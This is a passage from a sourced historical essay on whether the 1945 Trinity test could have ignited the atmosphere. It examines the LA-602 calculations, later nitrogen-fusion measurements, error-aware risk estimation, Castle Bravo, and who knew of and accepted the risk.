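At a safety factor of 1.6, energy is lost 1.6 times as fast as fusion releases it. The gain is 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus, so the loss is about 2.1 million. An average nucleus takes seven millionths of a second to react. In that time, about 14 MeV is lost per nucleus, while the reaction releases only 8.85 MeV. Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, the true cross section would have to be more than 3.2 barns, instead of the assumed 2, for the gain to exceed the loss. Measurements in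 the 1950s found it to be smaller than 2 barns. Thinner or denser air would make almost no difference to the safety factor, because the gain and the loss rise and fall together with how often particles meet.

Burning air also could not heat itself to 10 MeV. Heating one nitrogen nucleus to that temperature takes 15 MeV, not counting its electrons, and burning it releases only 8.85 MeV. A layer of air that burned completely and lost no energy still could not heat the next layer to 10 MeV. Only a bomb could produce that temperature, and the burning front would cool as soon as it left the region the bomb had heated.

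The figure of 1.6 is hard to reconcile with the official history, in which Hawkins wrote that the reaction fell short by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. The formula in LA-602 gives a gain of about 0.73 million MeV per second at that temperature, so a factor of 60 would require a loss of about 44 million. That is about twenty times the loss LA-602 gives at 10 MeV, and the loss must be lower at 3 MeV than at 10 MeV. So on LA-602's most pessimistic assumptions, the safety factor at 3 MeV is at most about 3.

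Hawkins was most likely reporting an older calculation that assumed the electrons were as hot as the nuclei. Under that assumption, the standard formula for bremsstrahlung gives a loss of roughly the right size. If so, the theorists realized at some point that the electrons would be cooler than the nuclei, and most of the apparent margin disappeared. The conclusion survived, but the correction shows how much a reassuring number can depend on a single unquestioned assumption. It also means that the margin the physicists had in mind in July 1945 may have been anywhere from 1.6 to 60.

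### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Because the safety margin was so small at 10 MeV, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. A very small hot region would not start ignition, because the alpha particles, which carry most of the energy from fusion, would escape into the cold air before transferring it to the hot air. The physicists had earlier assumed that the energy stayed where fusion released it, but they dropped that assumption here because it would have made even a tiny region seem large enough.

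LA-602 estimates that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius. The sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Giving each nucleus 15 MeV would take 6 × 10³² MeV, and the electrons raise the total to about 7.5 × 10³² MeV. The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the sphere would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms, even if all the energy went into the air.

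Trinity released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, equivalent to the fission of little more than one kilogram of material. LA-602 allows that at most 1% of a bomb's energy might heat the air, since nearly all the rest becomes radiation. On that figure, Trinity fell short of the energy needed for ignition by a factor of more than a hundred million.

LA-602 also considers a less favourable case, in which the nitrogen nuclei break up into carbon and oxygen, the reaction Bethe remembered Teller worrying about in 1942. These fragments carry more charge than an alpha particle and would stop sooner, so heating a sphere only about 7 metres in radius, with a volume of about 1,400 cubic metres, might be enough. That would take the complete fission of two or three thousand kilograms of material, before allowing for the 99% that goes to waste. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so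 burning would be harder to sustain, and the safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7.

Teller's hydrogen bomb was more worrying than a fission bomb. Deuterium nuclei have a single charge, so electrons passing them radiate weakly, and more of the energy stays in fast-moving particles that could heat the air. LA-602 leaves open the possibility that such a bomb could reach the dangerous temperature, but only if it were far bigger than the bombs then under consideration, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

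Two omissions in LA-602 exaggerate the danger of ignition. The paper leaves out some known effects that would waste part of the bomb's energy, because their size was uncertain. Its comparison of energy gain and loss also ignores the cooling of the hot air as it expands.

### Why a larger fire would lose heat faster

For a bomb large enough to heat the required volume, LA-602 relies on the inverse Compton effect, in which X-rays cool the hot air by taking energy from its electrons. Teller had overlooked this cooling in his first plans for the Super. An X-ray travels some 40 metres or more through air between collisions with electrons, so it usually escapes a small ball of hot air without hitting anything, but is likely to collide with electrons in a larger one. A low-energy X-ray can come out of a collision with several times the energy it had before.

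Burning air would hold its heat less well as it grew, unlike an ordinary fire, which holds its heat better because it has less surface for its volume. As the hot region grew thicker, each X-ray would stay in it longer and collide more often, and each collision would take more energy from the electrons. The energy lost per nucleus would keep rising, while the energy gained from fusion per nucleus would stay the same.

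Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied this to a reaction that had already started to spread. It would travel outwards as a shell, and once the shell was large, any part of it would look like a flat front moving through the air. They calculated that the inverse Compton effect would become important after the front had travelled about a hundred metres, far less than the depth of the atmosphere. They admitted that their numbers might be somewhat wrong, but even a larger error would only change the distance at which the front died out, because the energy loss would still eventually overtake the gain.

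Wiescher and Langanke take the opening summary of LA-602 to mean that larger bombs left a potential danger of ignition. They quote its statement that the dangerous temperatures are out of reach unless bombs become much bigger. In the next sentence, which they do not quote, LA-602 concludes that even with bombs of the required size, the inverse Compton effect would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

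### What the three physicists still doubted

The text of LA-602 ends more cautiously than its summary. The argument about inverse Compton cooling assumes that the reaction spreads as a flat front. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted "the distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going in the atmosphere. They did not describe one, and their energy balance would still apply to it, since each region would have to gain more energy than it lost. But near 10 MeV, without the extra cooling, losses were only 1.6 times gains. The inverse Compton argument therefore mattered there, and they could not prove that it held for every way the reaction might spread.

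The physicists also worried about a reaction that started and then died out as predicted. Even if it stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, the shock through the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air might be catastrophic worldwide. A sphere of air 300 metres in radius contains enough nitrogen to release the energy of about 1.5 million megatons of TNT if all of it fused, about 75 million times the energy of Trinity. If only one percent fused, the explosion would still be far larger than any people have caused. A safety factor above 1 rules out a reaction that spreads without limit, but ruling out this smaller disaster depends on the physicists' other argument, that no foreseeable bomb could heat enough air to start the reaction.

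LA-602 considers contamination from burning air. It does not examine how neutrons from the bomb itself would affect nitrogen, as Wiescher points out in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024). Those neutrons turn some nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases too little energy to threaten ignition, but later tests produced enough carbon-14 to temporarily double its share in the atmosphere.

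LA-602 concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction between nitrogen nuclei could spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. Its last sentence calls for further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Measuring the nitrogen cross section would have been the most useful experiment. A result below 2 barns would have confirmed the central assumption and widened the margin at 10 MeV. Physicists could make that measurement with an accelerator, a few nuclei at a time, without an explosion.

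## Was the conclusion right, and how far could it have been trusted in 1945?

LA-602 reached the right conclusion. Since July 1945, physicists have measured the key quantity, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The Soviet Union has exploded a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and two theorists have published a more general proof that neither the air nor the sea can carry a nuclear detonation. A physicist judging the danger in July 1945 had no measurement of nitrogen fusion and probably no finished report.

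### Measuring nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had ended LA-602 by asking for further work, and the hydrogen bomb made it urgent. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would build one. Alexander Zucker arrived at Oak Ridge that August with a new doctorate. According to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, he and Royce Jones had a device by November that stripped three electrons from nitrogen atoms, giving them enough charge to be accelerated. The laboratory then spent about nine months building a cyclotron, a circular accelerator, inside one of the magnets that had separated the uranium. It began operating in 1952, according to Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

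Zucker and his colleague Harry Reynolds concluded that the cross section was too small to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke likewise report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed. A smaller cross section widens the safety margin. If the true value were 1 barn instead of 2, for example, the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to 3.2.

The group's first published data were more limited than this verdict suggests. In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) fired nitrogen at various targets, moved each target to a Geiger counter and identified the products by how fast they decayed. This method cannot detect magnesium-24, the product that mattered most in LA-602, because magnesium-24 is not radioactive. The group also had no clean nitrogen target and gave yields only relative to a reaction in carbon. Their ions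 carried up to 30 MeV, but only half of that is available for a reaction when one nitrogen nucleus hits another at rest. In air at a temperature of 10 MeV, more than half of the reactions would happen in collisions above 15 MeV.

A later experiment filled much of this gap. DeYoung, then at the University of Notre Dame, used gamma rays to identify eleven product nuclei at collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV. The total cross section levelled off at a lower value than earlier data on similar nuclei had suggested. It fluctuated by only one or two per cent, with no energy at which nitrogen suddenly reacted much more readily.

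According to Y-12's history, Zucker's task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. Zucker recalled that nobody told the experimenters this directly, and his recollection is the better evidence, although he may well have guessed the purpose. It is also unclear whether his result came before the first full-scale hydrogen-bomb test, in November 1952.

### What the bomb tests could and could not show

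Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear persisted throughout the American test programme. Underwater tests raised a new fear of a chain reaction in the sea, because water is about a thousand times denser than air and contains far more hydrogen. Before the 1946 tests in the Pacific, the commander, Admiral William Blandy, assured the public that this would not happen. He was right, because, as Wiescher explains, fusion between hydrogen and oxygen, the main elements in water, is extremely rare and releases little energy.

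The largest test came in 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The air did not burn, but this bomb was also far too weak to check LA-602's energy balance. Heating the 57-metre sphere in LA-602 to 10 MeV would take about 29,000 megatons, nearly 600 times the energy the bomb released.

The comparison is closer in LA-602's less favourable case, where a sphere only 7 metres in radius might be enough. That sphere needs about 40 to 60 megatons, roughly the yield of the Soviet bomb. The bomb still fell far short, because nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature required. But by 1961 nobody could rely on bombs having too little total energy, as the physicists of 1946 could. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that it was lucky the limits were never tested.

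A safe test is therefore weaker evidence than a proof. It shows that one bomb, in one place, did not ignite the atmosphere, but not how close it came to doing so. Repeating the test helps little. If a hundred identical bombs had exploded safely, we could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of ignition was below about 3% per bomb. The bombs actually tested were not identical, and they kept getting larger.

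The record of safe tests is also subject to a selection effect. Nobody would have survived to record a test that ignited the atmosphere, so any historian would see only safe tests, whether the tests were harmless or humanity was lucky. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how two other researchers found this flaw in an argument that a particle collider was safe because the Earth had survived for so long.

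### Weaver and Wood's proof

Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, avoided these problems by asking what any nuclear detonation would need to keep spreading. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), they derived conditions that such a wave must satisfy to travel an arbitrarily great distance through a layer of gas or liquid. If any one of these conditions fails, the wave dies out, however powerful the bomb that started it. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

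Weaver and Wood analyze two kinds of detonation. In one, the hot matter and the radiation passing through it have similar temperatures. In the other, the case LA-602 mainly considered, the matter is much hotter than the radiation. They also calculate how much fusion chain reactions could contribute, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had only judged that their exaggerated cross section was large enough to account for them.

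The proof is much better evidence than the tests because it applies to bombs that nobody has built. It is still a human argument that relies on measured quantities and established physics, and it assumes a simple layered geometry. Few physicists doubt it. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, call the idea of igniting the atmosphere a "red herring".

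### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

In July 1945 there was no such proof. The best available argument was the one inside Los Alamos, and even if that argument showed ignition to be impossible, somebody could have made a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to allow for this in any estimate of a very small risk. Physicists who calculate a probability of catastrophe are really giving the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

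total risk = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it contains a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. If there is a flaw, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand too. The first part of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

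An argument that ignition is impossible sets the first part to zero, so all the remaining risk is in the second. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise argues that when the calculated risk of a dangerous experiment is low enough, the calculation is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake could just as easily make most estimates too high as too low, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also answer the objection that, because nobody can ever eliminate the chance of a mistake, their method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Dropping a pencil, they reply, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Atmospheric ignition did have a plausible mechanism, and several leading physicists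 had taken it seriously.

To show how often careful arguments are seriously flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of medical journals. It estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this estimate as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts, where staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

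The theorists' own record in the Manhattan Project is more relevant and worse. Teller's first calculations for the Super left out radiation, and his later ones left out inverse Compton cooling until 1944. Both mistakes made ignition look easier than it was. A serious mistake about electron temperature, which probably lay behind the official history's factor of 60, made ignition look harder, but the argument that relied on it still reached the right conclusion.

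### What a careful outsider should have believed

Suppose that in July 1945 a physicist with no stake in the bomb had been allowed to see everything at Los Alamos. Given the theorists' record, this outsider should have put the chance of a serious flaw in the assessment nearer to one in ten than one in a thousand. The outsider's estimate of the overall risk of ignition would then have depended mostly on the chance of ignition if there was a flaw. The table shows how much the estimate changes with that chance.

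| Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of ignition if there is one | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The most obvious worry was the unmeasured nitrogen cross section, and the Manhattan Project had recently found another cross section to be much larger than expected. Chadwick and Reed write that in 1942 theory gave no reason to expect deuterium to fuse much more readily with tritium than with itself. When physicists measured the deuterium-tritium reaction in 1943, they found it roughly a hundred times as likely as deuterium fusing with itself. The cause was a resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei combine unusually well. An outsider who knew of this would have asked whether nitrogen had a resonance too.

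Physicists in 1945 already knew from quantum mechanics that a resonance can enlarge a nucleus's effective size only up to a limit set by the wavelength of the colliding particles, which shrinks as their mass and energy increase. The resonance between deuterium and tritium occurs at low energy between very light nuclei, where the limit is several barns. For two nitrogen nuclei colliding at 15 MeV, a single resonance could add at most a few tenths of a barn, too little to raise the cross section from 2 barns to the 3.2 that would eliminate the safety margin. A resonance could matter more at lower energies, but the simplest version of LA-602's calculation used 2 barns there as well and still showed that the air would cool.

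The temperature was an even stronger reason for confidence. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Bethe had estimated that the first bomb would not make the air hot or dense enough to ignite. At five million degrees, Gamow's formula for tunnelling through the Coulomb barrier reduces the rate of nitrogen fusion by a factor of more than 10^200. No plausible mistake about the size of the nucleus could offset that. The air could have ignited only if Bethe's temperature estimate was too low by a factor of thousands and the energy balance was also wrong.

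The amount of plutonium in the bomb also limited the energy it could release. Trinity contained about 6 kilograms, which would have released about a tenth of a megaton if every nucleus had split. Even LA-602's smaller sphere needs at least 400 times that energy. The betting pool at Trinity showed that the scientists were very unsure how much of the plutonium would split, but even complete fission would have fallen far short of the energy required. The physicists knew enough in 1945 to work this out, although there is no record of whether anyone did.

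These arguments support each other because they can fail separately. If an outsider had given the temperature estimate and the energy balance each a one-in-a-hundred chance of being badly wrong, and the two mistakes were independent, the chance of both would have been one in 10,000. Even then, both errors would have had to be in the dangerous direction and large enough to allow ignition. But the assumption of independence is weak, because the same small group had produced both arguments using the same physics, and nobody outside the project had checked them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared misunderstanding would have been ten times the chance of two independent mistakes.

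*Probing the Improbable* divides mistakes into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. A shared misunderstanding would most likely have been an error of theory. The paper's historical example is Lord Kelvin, who estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because he compared the heat the Earth had lost with known sources of heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. LA-602 similarly compares energy gained with energy lost. Fermi reportedly worried about an undiscovered phenomenon, which would have led to this kind of mistake.

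By 1945, however, physicists knew far more about nuclei than Kelvin had known about the inside of the Earth. They understood how stars burn, and cosmic rays had always been striking nitrogen nuclei in the upper air at much higher energies than a bomb could produce, without starting a reaction that spread. That evidence did not cover a large volume of very hot air, but it made an unknown source of energy less likely. A careful outsider could reasonably have put the risk below one in 10,000. A figure as low as one in a billion would have been hard to defend, because nobody could be that sure they hadn't missed something.

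### Castle Bravo, a calculation that failed

Scientists from the same laboratory later got a different thermonuclear calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb named Shrimp at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The bomb released 15 megatons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6.

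Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. Shrimp's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, and about 40% of the lithium was the light isotope, lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6 it produces tritium, which fuses very readily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated the rest of the lithium, which was lithium-7, as almost inert. But fast neutrons can make tritium from lithium-7 too, so the bomb had much more fuel than they had counted. Ord and colleagues repeat this account and classify the mistake as an error in the model. (They say that the designers neglected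 the "decay" of lithium-7, which is a slip, because lithium-7 is stable until something hits it.)

The explanation may be wrong, and Bates and Chadwick (2024) call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. The designers very likely knew about the reaction, because the chemist Willard Libby had raised it with the government's atomic advisers in March 1953, a year before the test. He wanted the lithium cross sections measured at the relevant energies before the government spent $150 million on a plant to produce lithium-6. At the same meeting, the mathematician John von Neumann said it was unclear how much lithium-6 a bomb needed, and that natural lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, might work.

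If Bates and Chadwick are right, Bravo is a poor example of scientists forgetting a reaction, but it still shows an expert calculation failing when everyone knew the stakes were high. The designers had far more experience than the theorists of 1945, and they still predicted a yield that was too low by a factor of about two.

### One right and one wrong

Toby Ord later compared the two cases in *The Precipice*. Los Alamos made two major thermonuclear calculations where an error could do great harm, and it got one right and one wrong. Ord argues that this record did not justify enough confidence to stake humanity's future on the laboratory's calculations, though he warns that it does not mean the atmosphere had a 50% chance of igniting.

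Ord is right to reject the 50% figure. One failure in two is evidence about how often the laboratory's arguments were flawed. His own formula multiplies that rate by the chance of ignition if the argument was flawed, which was very small. An outsider who gave the argument a 50% chance of being flawed, and ignition a one-in-10,000 chance if it was, would have put the total risk at one in 20,000.

Two cases are also too few to give an error rate, and they aren't a random sample. People remember Bravo because it went wrong. The laboratory made many other predictions about its bombs, and a fair estimate of its reliability would include them. The pair is better used to show that brilliant physicists can make large mistakes about nuclear fusion.

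A mistake as large as Bravo's would have undermined only part of the case against ignition. LA-602's lowest safety factor is 1.6, so underestimating the gain by a factor of two would have eliminated the margin at 10 MeV. The same mistake about the Trinity bomb's energy would have made no practical difference, because even if all of that energy had heated the air, it would have been less than a millionth of what LA-602's 57-metre sphere required.

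### Does a wide margin make the difference?

Defenders of the Los Alamos physicists can reply that the two calculations had different aims. The designers of Bravo tried to predict the yield as accurately as they could, so underrating any effect would make their prediction wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger, so they could be wrong about the cross section, the energy of each reaction and where that energy went, and the air would still not burn.

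This reply is largely right about mistakes in the quantities that the three physicists exaggerated, and later measurements support it, because the true cross section was lower than the one they used. The same policy would have helped the designers of Bravo. If they had assumed that all the lithium would make tritium as readily as lithium-6, their upper limit for the yield would have been much higher, which would have given them a reason to clear a larger area.

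A bounding argument gives much less protection against omissions. Ord and colleagues conclude that conservative estimates are not enough, because a pessimistic value for every quantity in a model doesn't help if the model is incomplete. LA-602 left out the reaction between the bomb's own neutrons and nitrogen, much as Bravo's designers, on the usual account, left out the one between neutrons and lithium-7. The omission in LA-602 did not undermine its conclusion, but that was because the reaction releases very little energy, not because the margin was wide.

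The two calculations therefore differ in which mistakes they could contain and still reach the right conclusion. The best protection against an omission is a second argument that doesn't depend on the same model. In 1945 the small quantity of plutonium in the bomb provided one, since it limited the energy available however the nitrogen reacted. Bravo's designers had no comparable protection, because the yield depended on the processes they were unsure about.

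Direct measurement would have helped too. Compton and Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 that the question needed experiments, and nearly three years passed before Trinity. The Oak Ridge cyclotron later took about nine months to build, once Zucker had a source of nitrogen ions. A wartime version would have been harder, because nobody had yet studied such reactions and the magnets later used in Zucker's machine were needed to separate uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

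## Who accepted the risk, and by what standard?

No known wartime document records anyone accepting the risk of igniting the atmosphere or stating how small that risk had to be. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability of ignition. Converting a ratio of 1.6 into a probability requires judging how likely the physicists were to be wrong by that much. The official history is no more exact. Hawkins wrote, in a passage that Nautilus quotes, that the losses would exceed the gains "by a reasonable factor". The best-known probability, three in a million, comes from a Sunday newspaper supplement published fourteen years after Trinity.

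### Three in a million

In "The Bomb – The End of the World?", published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been above "approximately three in one million". She wrote that the figure was "slightly less", so the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

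The passage is hard to believe, even apart from the doubts about the interview. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Compton had set a limit and the answer had then fallen just inside it. No known calculation from the project could have given a probability, because the theorists were comparing energies.

Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, describes a stricter condition with no number in it. He and Oppenheimer agreed at the lake that nobody should make the bomb unless the theorists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. In Buck's account, Compton added that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations, then Compton never checked for himself that the theorists had met the condition he remembered setting.

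Some later accounts misquote Buck's figure of three in a million. Horgan gave it as one in three million in 2015 and again in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). That is a ninth of Buck's figure, so the error makes Compton look much more cautious than he does in Buck's account.

Teller also quoted similar odds, recalling in a Web of Stories interview that the wartime estimates had given an "assurance of one in a million" and that later work had reduced the chance to nothing, or "one in many trillions". He was plainly speaking loosely. Compton may have said something similar to Buck, who then mistook a physicist's way of saying "hardly any chance" for a rule, but this is a guess.

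### Dudley's article and Bethe's reply

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived Buck's figure in November 1975. His article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "The Ultimate Catastrophe", described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea and melt the planet to its core. He quoted the figure correctly and treated it as the project's own estimate.

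Bethe answered in the same journal in 1976. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote; "it is simply impossible." Dudley accepted some of the criticism but raised new possibilities, among them a reaction between hydrogen nuclei in the ocean. The editor, Bernard Feld, then closed the correspondence, pointing out that ordinary hydrogen needs conditions like those inside the Sun to fuse.

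Meanwhile, a federal official had asked the Livermore weapons laboratory about the article. Its director replied on 23 December, within weeks of publication. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a new computer calculation that made nitrogen nuclei five times as large a target as their real size and set off 375 megatons among them. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. (Batzel's references also settle when LA-602 became public: he lists it as declassified on 2 February 1973.)

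Bethe had been less absolute thirty years earlier. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. He set out his reasons in the *Bulletin* in March 1946 (Bethe, 1946), so the public had a version of the argument long before LA-602 was released. He called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", but allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was wrong on some point.

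In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject after his exchange with Dudley and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. That seems likely. The physics had become more certain by 1976, but Bethe was also describing his own earlier state of mind, and in 1946 he had called the public's concern "very well taken".

### What the number would have meant

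About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a project that ran a risk just inside Buck's limit of three in a million would have accepted an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. With the misquoted figure, the expected loss would have been about 770. These are averages over two possible outcomes: either the bomb ignited the air and killed everyone, or it did not. They only let us compare a small chance of a huge loss with ordinary losses.

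An expected loss of 7,000 lives is small compared with the losses of the war. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of Trinity by the Los Alamos historian Carr (2021), gives the war's death toll as about 60 million. That averages more than 27,000 deaths a day over six years, so the expected loss equals about six hours of the war. Someone who thought the bomb would end the war even a day sooner could have judged the risk worth taking.

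That reasoning counts only people alive in 1945. If a thousand times as many people would have lived later, the expected loss rises to about 7 million lives. The limit of three in a million also covered only one explosion. Governments later set off roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and at that risk for each, the combined chance of ending the world would have been about 0.15%.

A limit this low would also have been almost impossible to apply. Suppose an outsider in July 1945 had put the chance of a serious flaw in the theorists' argument at one in ten. The total risk would then have been below three in a million only if the chance of ignition, given such a flaw, was below three in 100,000. Nobody could have calculated that second number, because it is the chance of ignition if the calculations are wrong. Someone would have had to guess it, and whether the test went ahead would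 have depended on the guess.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped the test

The evidence about who had heard of the question is uneven, particularly near the top.

| Person | What he is known to have heard | Power over the test |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Took the question to Compton in 1942 | Directed the laboratory and could have refused to fire |
| Groves | Heard Fermi's joke before the test; no earlier briefing is documented | Commanded the project and ordered the date |
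| Conant | Knew that scientists had once discussed it | Could have gone to Stimson |
| Stimson | Received a memorandum on the hydrogen bomb in 1944; no known warning about the air | Groves's civilian superior |
| Truman | Nothing on record | Final authority |

Groves certainly knew about the possibility of ignition by the night of the test. Carr recounts that Groves was displeased when Fermi offered bets on the end of the world, but later decided that the talk had "served to smooth down the frayed nerves" at the base camp. In this account, Groves treated the talk of ignition as a matter of morale. He may have been right to do so if Oppenheimer had already told him that the theorists had ruled ignition out, but no document shows when or how he learned that.

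Groves prepared for a bomb that was too strong. CND Salisbury quotes Ellsberg as writing that Groves drafted a press release in case the explosion killed Oppenheimer and the other observers.

It is less clear whether Stimson and Truman knew of the risk. Serber's story of repeated questions from Washington implies that somebody there knew, but he did not say who. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog essay based on Ellsberg's book, states that there is no record of the scientists informing any president. The essay gives no source for this, and a missing record is weak evidence about a project that did much of its business in conversation. But no source shows that Truman, who had been President for only three months at the time of the Trinity test, knowingly accepted the risk.

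Carr writes that in the last 45 seconds of the countdown, only a malfunction or Donald Hornig, a young chemist with his hand on a cut-off switch, could stop the test. Hornig's job was to watch the equipment. He was waiting for an order to abort and had no reason to give one himself.

It is hard to name anyone who accepted the risk, because the theorists reported that there was none. Oppenheimer believed them, and everyone above him who had heard of the matter relied on him or on someone who had spoken to him. Nobody told them that some chance of ending the world remained, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth taking.

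### Secrecy and review

In his Web of Stories interview, Teller said that Compton took the danger of igniting the world seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work. If he was right, the fear helped to create Los Alamos. The official history gives other reasons. According to Hawkins and colleagues, by October 1942 the work was scattered among too many universities, and nobody could design the weapon itself without bringing people together. Both accounts may be true, but Teller's is a single recollection from long afterwards.

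The Army chose Los Alamos partly for its isolation, which would keep secrets from spreading through the scientists' social and professional contacts. Physicists normally find each other's mistakes through those same contacts. In peacetime, a theorist who published a calculation about burning nitrogen could expect specialists in nuclear reactions, stars and hot gases to criticize it. At Los Alamos the critics were colleagues with the same deadline, and several of them had worked on the question together since Berkeley.

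The laboratory had one early outside review, by a committee that Groves appointed in the spring of 1943 to examine its programme. The official history devotes a section to the committee's report. Its task was to judge whether the laboratory could build a bomb, and nobody has shown that it considered atmospheric ignition. One member, John Van Vleck, had also been at the Berkeley meeting, so even this committee was not wholly independent.

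Secrecy had less effect within the project, where Bethe could tell Teller he was wrong and Teller could ask Konopinski to check. This internal criticism was probably enough to catch an ordinary error, but the project lacked a reader who had not already been persuaded.

### The date of the test

The project worked to a timetable from the start. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the bomb had to be ready by the time the factories had made enough uranium or plutonium for it. Groves ordered the Trinity test for 16 July because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and the American government wanted him to know beforehand whether he had an atomic bomb. The two leaders were to discuss the future of Europe and the war with Japan.

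By July 1945 the theorists had regarded atmospheric ignition as a closed question for years, and nothing suggests that anyone cut short a study of it to meet this date. The deadline mattered because it left no time to reopen the question. An accelerator measurement of nitrogen would have taken months, and a sceptic who arrived at the base camp on 15 July with a new objection would have had to convince Groves that night.

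A different alarm that weekend gives some idea of how the laboratory would have handled a warning about ignition. On 14 July, at Los Alamos, Edward Creutz fired a full-size copy of the bomb's explosive shell without plutonium. The first results indicated that the shell would not compress the core enough and that Trinity would fail. Carr describes how Bethe reviewed the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would most likely work after all. Oppenheimer remained so anxious that George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, bet him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would succeed.

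Bethe was right again, and he was probably the best person to ask. But as in 1942, one exceptional theorist, working fast, had reassured the director. A mistake about the Creutz test would have meant a failed explosion, yet the project had no slower or more demanding procedure for a question on which everyone's life depended.

Groves and Oppenheimer had set the explosion for four in the morning, when few people nearby would be awake to see it, but then it rained. Rain could wash radioactive debris out of the cloud and concentrate it on the ground below, so firing on time was dangerous. Postponing the test to another day would have left Truman without an answer as the conference opened. They waited ninety minutes instead, although more people would be awake by then. In the last forecast, the meteorologist called the weather at 5:30 "possible but not ideal", and they went ahead. The order to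 test on the 16th still stood, so they could delay for safety only within that day.

### Fallout, where the danger was real

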